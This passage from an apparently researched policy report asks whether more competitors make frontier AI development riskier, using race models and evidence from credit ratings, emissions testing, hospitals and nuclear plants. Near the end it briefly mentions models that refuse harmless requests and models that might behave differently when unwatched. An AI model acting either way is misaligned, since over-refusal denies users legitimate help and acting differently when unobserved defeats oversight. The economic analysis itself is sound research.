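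Slow or unreliable information can undo the restraint. Two firms may both carry on until disaster is certain if each would learn too late that the other had stopped, or if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop. Extra competitors would plausibly make trust harder. If a firm is 90% sure that any one rival is rational enough to stop, independently of the others, it is 81% sure that two rivals both are and 66% sure that four all are.

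In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety knowledge advances at its own speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety knowledge covers. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

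If the yearly risk beyond the safe level is a constant λ (lambda), the outcome depends on where λ falls:

| Risk beyond the safe level | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Race |
| λ between the two limits | Either race or keep to the safe pace |
| λ above (1 − g) × α | Keep to the safe pace, provided they start close enough to it |

The lower limit is what both firms gain by racing together. If the risk is smaller than that, neither has a reason to wait. The upper limit is what one firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is larger than that, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival doesn't. Between the two limits, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both may race even though both would prefer that neither did.

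When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because keeping to the safe pace then means giving up less growth.

Secrecy matters most in the middle range. If a firm's new model stays hidden until its release, the firm can build up a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. The firms can keep to an understanding despite a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous. With the same numbers and an interest rate that the paper also uses, the tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6.

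This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found a race safest when no team knows how far along any team is. But the teams in their model can't hold back in response to a rival doing so, while AI developers can, at least when they see each other's progress in time.

### What an entrant far behind changes

The models that include danger take the number of firms as given. A policy may not change that number, since a subsidised newcomer can push out an existing developer, as the free-entry calculations showed. Even then, by Polborn's reasoning, it would matter whether the newcomer was more reckless than the developer it replaced.

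They also assume that being first, or at least ahead, brings a large reward. In today's market, first place lasts only a few months and customers divide their spending among many developers, which would make an extra rival less important. But developers who believe that AGI will bring a lasting advantage will race for it anyway.

Competition can have other effects that most of the models leave out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait and learn from their rivals' experience. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that developers may compete to be safer if customers want safety and can recognise it. The results mostly show the direction of an effect but not its size, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) fits a race model to a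 possible period of rapid AI progress.

For compute grants and open weights, the most important assumption is that the newcomer is a real contender. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the case in which everyone can see everyone's capability shows how much depends on it:

leader's safety = lead over the second team/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, so its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. An entrant only 0.1 behind the leader would cut safety to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster to 80%. An entrant 0.4 behind would change neither number, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team.

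In the earlier table, average risk rises with every extra team because the model draws all teams from the same range, so each newcomer is as likely as any other team to land near the top. A start-up with a public compute grant doesn't have an equal chance. Even Korea's Motif was well behind the leaders, and most recipients of public compute aren't trying to build a general-purpose model. If these models of competition are roughly right, such entrants hardly affect how fast Anthropic, OpenAI and Google go.

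The distance at which a trailing developer stops affecting the leader's behavior depends on enmity. In the formula, the leader takes no risks once its lead reaches e, the level of enmity. A leader that is 0.6 ahead is completely safe when enmity is 0.5, but its safety is only 0.6 when enmity is 1. A Chinese developer six months behind may therefore worry American companies and their government more than a Korean or European one at the same distance.

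A distant entrant matters more if the leaders want to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader gives up its advantage in return for safety by waiting while the follower keeps racing. A six-month pause might let a developer six months behind catch up, though it would probably take longer if the developer relied on copying. Copying closes about 14% of the gap each month at the rate estimated earlier, so a follower with no research of its own would still have 40% of the gap left after six months.

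Leaders also can't be sure which rivals are far behind. Google went from tenth place to first in eight weeks. Few grant recipients have the chips and staff to do the same, but a leader that sees only released models may react to a rival that isn't close. A developer looking for investors also has good reason to seem closer than it is.

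## What do cheaper compute and shared findings do to a race?

Both policies can change a race without adding competitors at the frontier. Cheaper compute changes what developers can spend on speed and safety, and published findings limit how far ahead any one developer can get. In formal models, a modest compute subsidy often makes a race more dangerous. Shared findings could in theory end the race, but only if the leaders published everything at once, which none of them does.

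### Cheaper compute for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. The most important number is θ (theta). The higher θ is, the harder it is to make a stronger model safe.

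Safety here means the odds against a developer causing a disaster. At odds of 19 to 1, a developer has a 5% chance of causing one. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. If there is a disaster, no one gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it uses for both performance and safety, its odds against disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, performance rises by 41% whatever θ is. The odds against disaster improve by 19% if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and worsen by 29% if θ is 2. When θ is 2, a developer that doubles its compute for performance has to quadruple its compute for safety to stay as safe as before.

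Real developers can divide their compute as they like. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this and found the same threshold. Among identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β (1 in this example). If θ is lower, cheaper compute makes the race safer.

Cheaper compute can slightly raise or slightly lower the risk of disaster. Suppose two developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, which would harm each of them as much as winning would benefit them. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 9.8%. By the paper's equations, halving the price of compute for both lowers this chance to 8.8% if θ is 0.5 and raises it to 10.8% if θ is 2.

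Nobody seems to have measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Bai and co-authors, in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they got larger. That is mildly encouraging, but harmless answers are only part of safety, and controlling a model that outperforms its supervisors could be much harder.

### A subsidy for one developer

Compute grants lower the price of compute for only some developers. The table continues the example with θ at 2, but only one of the two developers gets a discount.

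| Discount | Subsidised developer's chance of causing a disaster | Rival's chance | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 94% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 8.4% |

A 50% discount on compute for one developer makes both developers more dangerous. The subsidised developer builds a stronger model without enough safety work to match, and its rival cuts back slightly on safety to stay competitive. Total danger returns to its starting level only at a discount of about 94%.

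With a 99% discount, the subsidised developer buys about nine times as much compute for performance as it did without the discount, and over a hundred times as much for safety. Its rival now has only a 21% chance of winning and cuts its own compute for performance by almost a third. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as a government wants. But this assumes the developer cares only about winning. One that also wanted advanced AI as soon as possible would put more of the subsidy into speed.

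The model's discount applies to however much compute a developer buys. South Korea's teams got free chips, but only about a thousand each, so their grants were closer to the small subsidies in the table than to the large ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often. They also reacted to what their opponent had just done. However, a company with lawyers, customers and regulators may behave differently from someone playing a game.

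### The leader, the laggard and the cautious developer

Who gets the subsidy also matters. In another of Jensen and colleagues' examples, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and the government can halve the price of compute for either or both. If safety gets moderately harder as models improve, subsidising only the leader is best, because a longer lead relieves some of the competitive pressure on it. If safety gets much harder, subsidising nobody is best. Helping the laggard can be better when strong models are easy to make safe and every developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

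Public programmes mostly help developers that are behind, since the leaders can pay for their own chips. This brings the developers closer together, which is most dangerous when θ is high.

Subsidising the most safety-conscious developer can backfire, because a rival that cares less about safety may take more risks to catch up. If the rival had received the subsidy instead, it would have felt less pressure, and the cautious developer would not have cut corners to the same extent. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the cautious developer is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

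Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model by computer for many sets of values, mostly with two developers, rather than proving them in general. They also left out entry and exit, which both matter for compute grants. In the model, a grant can't attract a newcomer, and a developer with no real hope of winning can't leave. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the research, concludes that changing compute prices is not a very promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

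### One more equal competitor

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, varies the number of developers. It assumes that they are identical and that each has its own compute, so a newcomer doesn't take chips from the others.

The model covers a period of accelerating progress that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it.

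A developer that takes a month longer makes a catastrophe less likely. But with N developers, its delay removes only 1/N of the danger that a delay by all of them would remove, while it bears the whole cost of arriving late. It therefore accepts the extra month only if the same delay by everyone would reduce the industry's danger by at least

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a developer's chance of leading the market, and π (pi) is the leader's share of the industry's value. N × r is the part of the hurdle that comes from delaying the payoff, and r is multiplied by N because the developer removes only 1/N of the danger. The rest comes from the fear of losing the market to a rival. Under a rule that slowed everyone equally, nobody would fall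 behind by waiting, and the hurdle would be just r.

With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25%. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
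| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three developers would choose to spend 50%. The row for three developers is therefore an assumption, and only the other rows are results. When Gan used a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduced it to 3.8%. A fifth developer makes no difference in the main version, because four already spend everything left after safety research.

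The model also assumes that delay is useful. If safety knowledge didn't build up over time, going slowly would only expose the world to dangerous AI models for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

### Does the fourth developer speed up the other three?

The rise from 50% to 95% depends on a questionable assumption. Gan keeps the industry's total danger the same for a given research share, however many developers there are, so each developer's work becomes less dangerous when another joins. This helps isolate the effect of competition, but OpenAI's experiments wouldn't become safer if a company in Seoul started running its own.

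Gan also works out a version in which each developer's danger stays the same. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth developer would lead the other three to slow down slightly. The total danger still rises with each added developer, at least up to five, because each one is another place where something can go wrong.

A newcomer that starts well behind has even less effect on the others' speed. In Gan's contest, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a newcomer started a year behind three tied leaders, it would win about 12% of the time, and each leader would gain almost exactly as much from speeding up as it did before the newcomer arrived.

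Gan's results on voluntary restraint are also discouraging. If one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Bigger safety budgets help, but developers offset some of the benefit by going faster. If all three put 25% of their compute into safety instead of 5%, they raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%.

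### Publishing everything at once

In one version of Gan's model, the race disappears without any rule on speed. Every developer publishes each finding about capabilities immediately, so they all work from the same knowledge.

If all three developers publish their findings, none can get ahead, which removes the commercial reason to hurry. Publication also changes how each developer weighs the danger. When findings are kept private, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by doing the same. When findings are shared, its extra research moves everyone forward, but only a third as far as if all three had sped up. Each developer then weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the danger, so it makes the choice that the three would make together.

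The hurdle falls to r. Capability research drops from 50% to 0.06% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 6%. If publication removed only the commercial contest, capability research would take 0.33% of compute and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

The usual economic argument against making companies share their inventions is that they invest less when rivals get most of the benefit. That is a drawback for most technologies, but in Gan's model the lower investment makes the race safer.

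### What open-weight releases leave out

Real releases are much less complete. Most of the best open models come from followers and arrive months late, so they don't reduce the leaders' advantages over each other. In Gan's contest, a developer six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival still has 57% better odds.

Most releases also leave out the training data, the failed experiments and the work on the next model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes how much to publish as a strategic choice that depends on a company's business model and on regulation. A company choosing this way will tend to withhold whatever gives it the largest lead, which is what Gan's version requires it to publish.

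Gan's model also has no foreign rivals, but published findings cross borders. If American developers shared everything with each other by publishing it, Chinese developers would get it too and might not publish everything in return. At present, the sharing is mostly from Chinese followers to American leaders who keep their best models closed.

A race also makes full publication less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

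### When openness tightens the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion from Gan. He was writing about a high degree of openness, meaning the prompt release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and ideas. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them end up close to the best.

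A smaller lead could make it impossible for the leader to pause without being overtaken. Suppose that making a new system safe takes six months after the rest of it works. A leader with a year's advantage could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's advantage would lose first place. The same applies to precautions that make a system less effective. In one of Bostrom's examples, the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A larger group of close competitors is also more likely to include one reckless enough to go ahead without safeguards.

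Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly about what remains private once the findings are public. In Gan's model, nothing remains private, so all the developers finish at the same time, speed doesn't affect who leads the market, and nobody gains by skipping safety work. Bostrom argues that somebody still has to take the last step, and a careless developer can take it first. Gan's developers are also identical, so none is more reckless than the others.

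Bostrom's account fits today's industry better, where developers can use the same published methods and still build models of very different quality. But those differences limit the danger he describes, because followers that are short of chips tend to stay behind. A large compute grant to a developer that already uses open models could therefore make the race closer than either the grant or the open models would alone.

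Bostrom favours some forms of openness, such as publishing safety techniques and letting outsiders supervise developers' plans, and he thinks openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Developers can also reveal how capable their systems are without revealing how to build them. Jensen and colleagues cite a model in which this reduces risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. They also cite work in which a leader has reason to share some technology with a laggard if the laggard agrees to leave the race.

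### Waiting for a rival to test the risk

Openness can also make developers' systems more alike. Bostrom warned that AI systems built on the same code might share a flaw. In Choi and colleagues' model, this similarity affects when companies release their products.

Two firms each have a finished AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it first and then decide. Suppose the chance that a product is unsafe is 20%. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs 4.5 before the firm withdraws it. An immediate release therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period. Testing always shows whether a product is safe, but a firm that releases first keeps 65% of the market, rather than half, when its rival arrives.

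Those extra 15 percentage points matter only if both products are safe. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is 64%, so being first is worth 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.096. This is slightly less than the expected loss, so a firm waits if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to release early, it does the same, because the two would share the loss. If the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, being first is worth 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Each firm then releases early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited.

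Similarity can have the opposite effect when testing is poor, because a firm can learn from its rival's release whether its own product is safe. Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, the risk is 25%, and tests catch only 70% of unsafe products. If its rival releases early, a firm earns 0.19 by doing the same and 0.26 by waiting. If the rival waits, releasing early is slightly better (0.11 against 0.09). So one firm releases early and the other waits. At a somewhat higher risk, neither wants to go first, even though they would earn more in total if one did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. But if a disaster would do enormous harm to everyone else, society is better off when both firms wait.

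This decision differs from the ones that Jensen and colleagues and Gan study. In their papers, developers choose how much to spend on speed before they have a product, and they can't learn from a rival's disaster in time to change course.

Choi and colleagues favour public support for open weights, because cheap alternatives reduce the advantage of being first. They also favour public compute for academics, such as NAIRR, because it could lead to more varied approaches. The argument for compute works only if the leading companies adopt some of those approaches, or if the academics' own systems become competitive.

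Open weights also make products more similar, but the argument for them is stronger. In the example with perfect tests, reducing the first firm's market share from 65% to 62% would offset a shift from independent risks to identical ones. Open models could plausibly reduce the leaders' advantage by that much. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product after the first period. A developer can't do this once it has published the weights.

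## What happened to quality and safety in other industries when rivals entered?

Formal models can suggest the direction in which an extra competitor changes its rivals' behavior, but they give little idea of the size of the change. Economists have measured such effects in industries with better data than AI. Competition worsened credit ratings, car emissions tests and some laboratory research. It appears to have made English hospitals worse in the 1990s and better after 2006, and it did no visible harm at American nuclear plants.

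Few of these cases involve many new firms. In most, a small rival grew, or the government changed the rules so that existing firms had to compete harder. The cases are therefore better evidence about how existing firms react to competition than about how new firms behave.

### Customers who want a lenient answer

Credit rating agencies grade companies and their bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D for default. The agencies charge the companies they rate, so investors can use the ratings for free. Investors want accurate ratings, but the companies want high ones, which let them borrow more cheaply.

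Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating market. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied how the two agencies' ratings changed as a third, Fitch, grew. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share rose faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries as well as years.

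Moody's and S&P rated companies more generously where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for changes in their finances, the figure was one in nine.

The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In industries where Fitch had a low share, companies with a poor S&P rating ("speculative grade") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one. Where Fitch had a high share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

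Becker and Milbourn argue that a rating agency stays honest to protect its future business. An undeserved AAA pleases a customer today but damages the agency's reputation later, and if a rival will take some of the later business anyway, the agency has less reason to protect that reputation. Investors are also slow to discover that a rating was undeserved, since a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years. Becker and Milbourn mention research on stock analysts in which competition had the opposite effect. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and can soon check their short-term forecasts.

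Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. But Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's borrowing or profits. Accounting figures also predicted defaults as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, so the companies there weren't harder to judge. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question with the possibility of such a coincidence in mind, and set out the opposing view that agencies value their reputations too much to inflate ratings.

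The effect may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

Car emissions tests are a purer case of customers wanting leniency. New York State leaves the testing to private garages and fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage that loses a driver also loses profitable repair work.

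Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars fail, each extra rival led a garage to pass about one in a hundred of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

Bennett and colleagues didn't observe cheating directly, but several comparisons suggest that it happened. Garages that test only their own company's or city's vehicles didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Ordinary garages also didn't become more lenient with luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. The effect was about three times the average for cars built before 2001 and close to zero for newer cars, which have to meet a stricter rule that makes one common way of cheating much harder. Competition was the same for both groups of cars, so a fairly small change to the test seems to have been enough to protect it from the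 effects of competition.

Making the limit stricter may not be enough. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

New garages reacted most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. But with no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's. New garages would therefore be more lenient only with five or more rivals nearby, and about 94% of garages had fewer than that. These estimates cast doubt on Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that entrants lead a "race to the bottom".

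Competition also explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. An extra rival adds about one percentage point to that.

### Rushing to publish first

Scientists compete for credit rather than customers, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this competition makes scientists' work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The database scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could separate how carefully a team had worked from how important the protein was.

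They estimated each protein's importance from what researchers knew about it beforehand. They then compared proteins near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) with ones near the bottom (the 10th):

- The important proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, at roughly 11% against 7%.
- Teams finished them more than two months faster.
- The structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to take an average structure down to the bottom quarter.

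Hill and Stein tested whether work on important proteins suffered because those proteins are harder to work on. They looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams'. Their work on important proteins suffered less than other teams' did, but it should have suffered just as much if difficulty were the explanation.

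Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, in which they randomly varied how much competition a project appeared to face. Researchers who expected more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

This can happen even when the prize for winning isn't enormous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier paper on the same database, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. The winners got more attention, but not all of it.

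Most of the lost quality was eventually recovered because other teams solved the same protein structures again. Improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment, so this cost more than having the first team slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work since 1971 cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, at about $120,000 per structure.

### One health service, two kinds of competition

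England's National Health Service (NHS) tried competition between hospitals twice, with different rules and apparently opposite results.

From 1991, local health authorities bought care from hospitals and negotiated the price. They could see how long patients waited but knew very little about how good the treatment was. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, found that more competition was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients, but also with shorter waits. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits and economised on treatment quality because buyers could judge the waits much more easily.

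In a working-paper version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) used measures of competition based on the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive. They could also compare hospitals under different policies, because the government promoted competition until 1995, then lost interest, and discouraged it after 1997. The effect of competition on quality may not have been large. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) estimated a small effect using data from 1995 to 1998.

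In 2006 the NHS brought competition back, this time with prices that the government set. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and a new booking system showed waiting times. A website with death and infection rates followed in 2007.

In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied everywhere, but it could put real pressure only on hospitals with others nearby. If competition improved care, those hospitals should have improved more than isolated ones.

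After the reform, a hospital in a market that was 10% less concentrated had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% lower, or about a third of a percentage point against an average of 13.2%. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and spending didn't rise measurably. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect when they ran the same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform.

*When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016), a summary of the published version of the study, reports that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, and that the lives saved in 2007 were worth almost $500 million.

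When prices are fixed, competition can improve quality because hospitals have no other way to attract patients. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients, receiving £1,000 and spending £900 on each. Better care would cost another £20 per patient. If there is no other hospital nearby, better care might attract only 5% more patients, and the hospital's profit would fall from £10,000 to £8,400. If there are several rivals nearby, it might attract 30% more, and profit would rise to £10,400.

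The price has to be high enough, though. At £920 per patient, the better care would use up the whole margin, so no number of extra patients would make it worthwhile.

In economic theory, competition can either raise or lower quality if hospitals can also cut prices. A buyer who can't judge the treatment may well choose the cheaper hospital, and a hospital can charge less by employing fewer nurses.

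The evidence for the 2006 reform has weaknesses. Ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so these patients didn't choose where to go. Gaynor and colleagues treat their survival as a sign of how well the whole hospital works, which is reasonable but indirect. Infection rates and waiting times didn't respond to competition. Without controls for patients' health, staffing and other factors, the estimate for heart-attack deaths in hospital was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for deaths from all causes held up. Bevan and Skellern reviewed this literature in the British Medical Journal and questioned whether it justified the government's plans to extend competition.

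American research on hospitals with fixed prices is also mixed. Gaynor and colleagues cite several studies in which competition reduced heart-attack deaths, but a study from the Los Angeles area found the opposite.

### Reactors and airlines

Of these industries, nuclear power is the closest to AI in the harm a bad accident could do. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

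*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions became less common at the sold reactors, and workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Hausman concludes that safety was, if anything, better at the reactors facing the market. Those reactors also generated considerably more electricity.

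The likely reason is that a stopped reactor became very expensive for its owner. Reactors cost little to run compared with competing gas and coal plants, so they earned large margins. At an assumed margin of $20 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $480,000 each day it is idle. A utility with regulated prices could pass many of its costs on to customers, so it had less reason to worry about idle reactors.

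Even the improvement is in some doubt. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected what it describes as problems with the data and methods in this research, and found a much smaller effect on the events that can start an accident. The effect was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Even if safety did not improve, these results do not show the deterioration that critics had feared.

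Hausman gives several reasons for caution. Nobody can directly measure the chance of a meltdown, so the study assumes that a reactor with fewer small incidents is also less likely to have a very large one. The owner's incentive to keep a plant safe depends on a strong regulator that will shut it down if it is unsafe. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has no future profits to protect and might skip repairs.

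Airlines offer a more direct test of that last point about profit. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other incidents, especially the smaller ones. This doesn't prove that thin margins cause accidents, since bad management could cause both. The study also measured profits, not the number of rivals. American flying continued to get safer after the government stopped controlling fares in 1978, but the safety regulator kept its powers.

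### What separates the good cases from the bad

The table compares the cases on five conditions that could explain the results. Some of the entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Could customers judge quality? | Could prices fall? | Who bore the harm? | Did being first pay? | Outside control of quality | Quality under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Yes, but they wanted high ratings | Yes | Investors | No | Weak | Worse |
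| Emissions tests | Yes, but they wanted to pass | No | The public | No | Audits | Slightly worse |
| Protein structures | Partly | No price | Later researchers | Yes | Peer review | Worse |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times only | Yes | Patients | No | Government | Worse |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | Partly | No | Patients | No | Government | Better |
| American reactors | No | Yes | Owners and the public | No | Strong regulator | Same or better |

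Six cases are too few to settle how much each of the five conditions matters, but some comparisons help. The state fixed the price of both hospital care and emissions tests, yet competition improved hospital care and made emissions testing worse. The difference is that patients and the government both want patients to survive, whereas drivers want a pass whether or not the car is clean. Competition gives customers more of what they want and can recognise, so it improves safety only if that includes safety.

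AI customers want some kinds of safety. A company that lets a model edit its files will notice if the model deletes them, and can switch to a competitor within days. More developers should mean fewer failures of this kind. But customers can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or would behave differently if nobody were watching. Some customers, more like drivers at a garage than patients, also dislike safeguards, because a cautious model refuses harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

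Developers can also compete on price, so they resemble English hospitals in the 1990s more than those after 2006. Free open-weight models have already pushed prices down. If a developer spends less on safety work that customers can't see, it can use the savings to lower its prices or make its model more capable, and either will win it business.

AI developers rarely hold the lead for long, but the protein results suggest that even a modest reward for being first makes people hurry.

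A regulator can change how new rivals affect quality and safety. The nuclear industry's regulator inspects every plant and can close it. Frontier AI has nothing so well established, although the EU's AI Act puts some duties on developers of the largest models. The emissions tests suggest that a rule may achieve little if the people applying it can get around it. The credit ratings suggest that if AI developers choose and pay the companies that check their models, and those companies compete for the work, the most lenient tester may win the most business.

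The table leaves out profit, but rating agencies, reactor owners and airlines all seem to have been more careful when they had more to lose. In the simple market with a fixed entry cost described earlier, adding a fourth firm cuts each firm's gross profit by 44%. A developer in the four-firm market would therefore lose much less if an accident put it out of business. The effect should be strongest for developers that sell only models and compete with free ones, and weakest for companies like Google that have large profits from other businesses.

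### Harms that fall on everyone

These studies counted events common enough for statistics, such as failed tests, poor structures and deaths in hospital, and none of them measured a catastrophe. An industry can get better at preventing common failures, because each one costs it money, without getting better at preventing a disaster that has never happened. Small reactor incidents are probably a fair guide to the danger of a large one, because both can start with the same faulty equipment. The connection is much less certain for AI. A model that makes fewer mistakes in everyday work could still be more dangerous, since the same abilities make it more useful to an attacker and harder to control.

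A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It therefore has reason to pay for only a hundredth of the safety the risk would justify. Owners of nuclear plants have the same problem, which is one reason Hausman gives for strict regulation. The gap exists even with a single developer, so limiting the number of competitors would not close it.

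The developer's owners and staff would suffer in a worldwide disaster like everyone else, so they have a reason to be careful that a garage owner doesn't have. But they would bear only a tiny part of the total harm, and they may believe that a less careful rival would cause the disaster anyway.

Averages also matter less if, as in Polborn's model, the danger depends on the most reckless developer. The hospital results cover only the change in the average, but Bennett and colleagues also looked at the extremes among garages. Competition clearly reduced the share of very strict garages, from 10.9% to 9.1%, while the increase in very lenient ones was too small to be statistically significant.

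The other industries could also correct their mistakes. Biologists repeated the poor experiments, and the NHS changed its rules after the 1990s. Mistakes are harder to correct in AI, because nobody can recall published weights and a stricter national regulator can't make a foreign developer more careful.

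## Have more rivals weakened safety work at AI companies?

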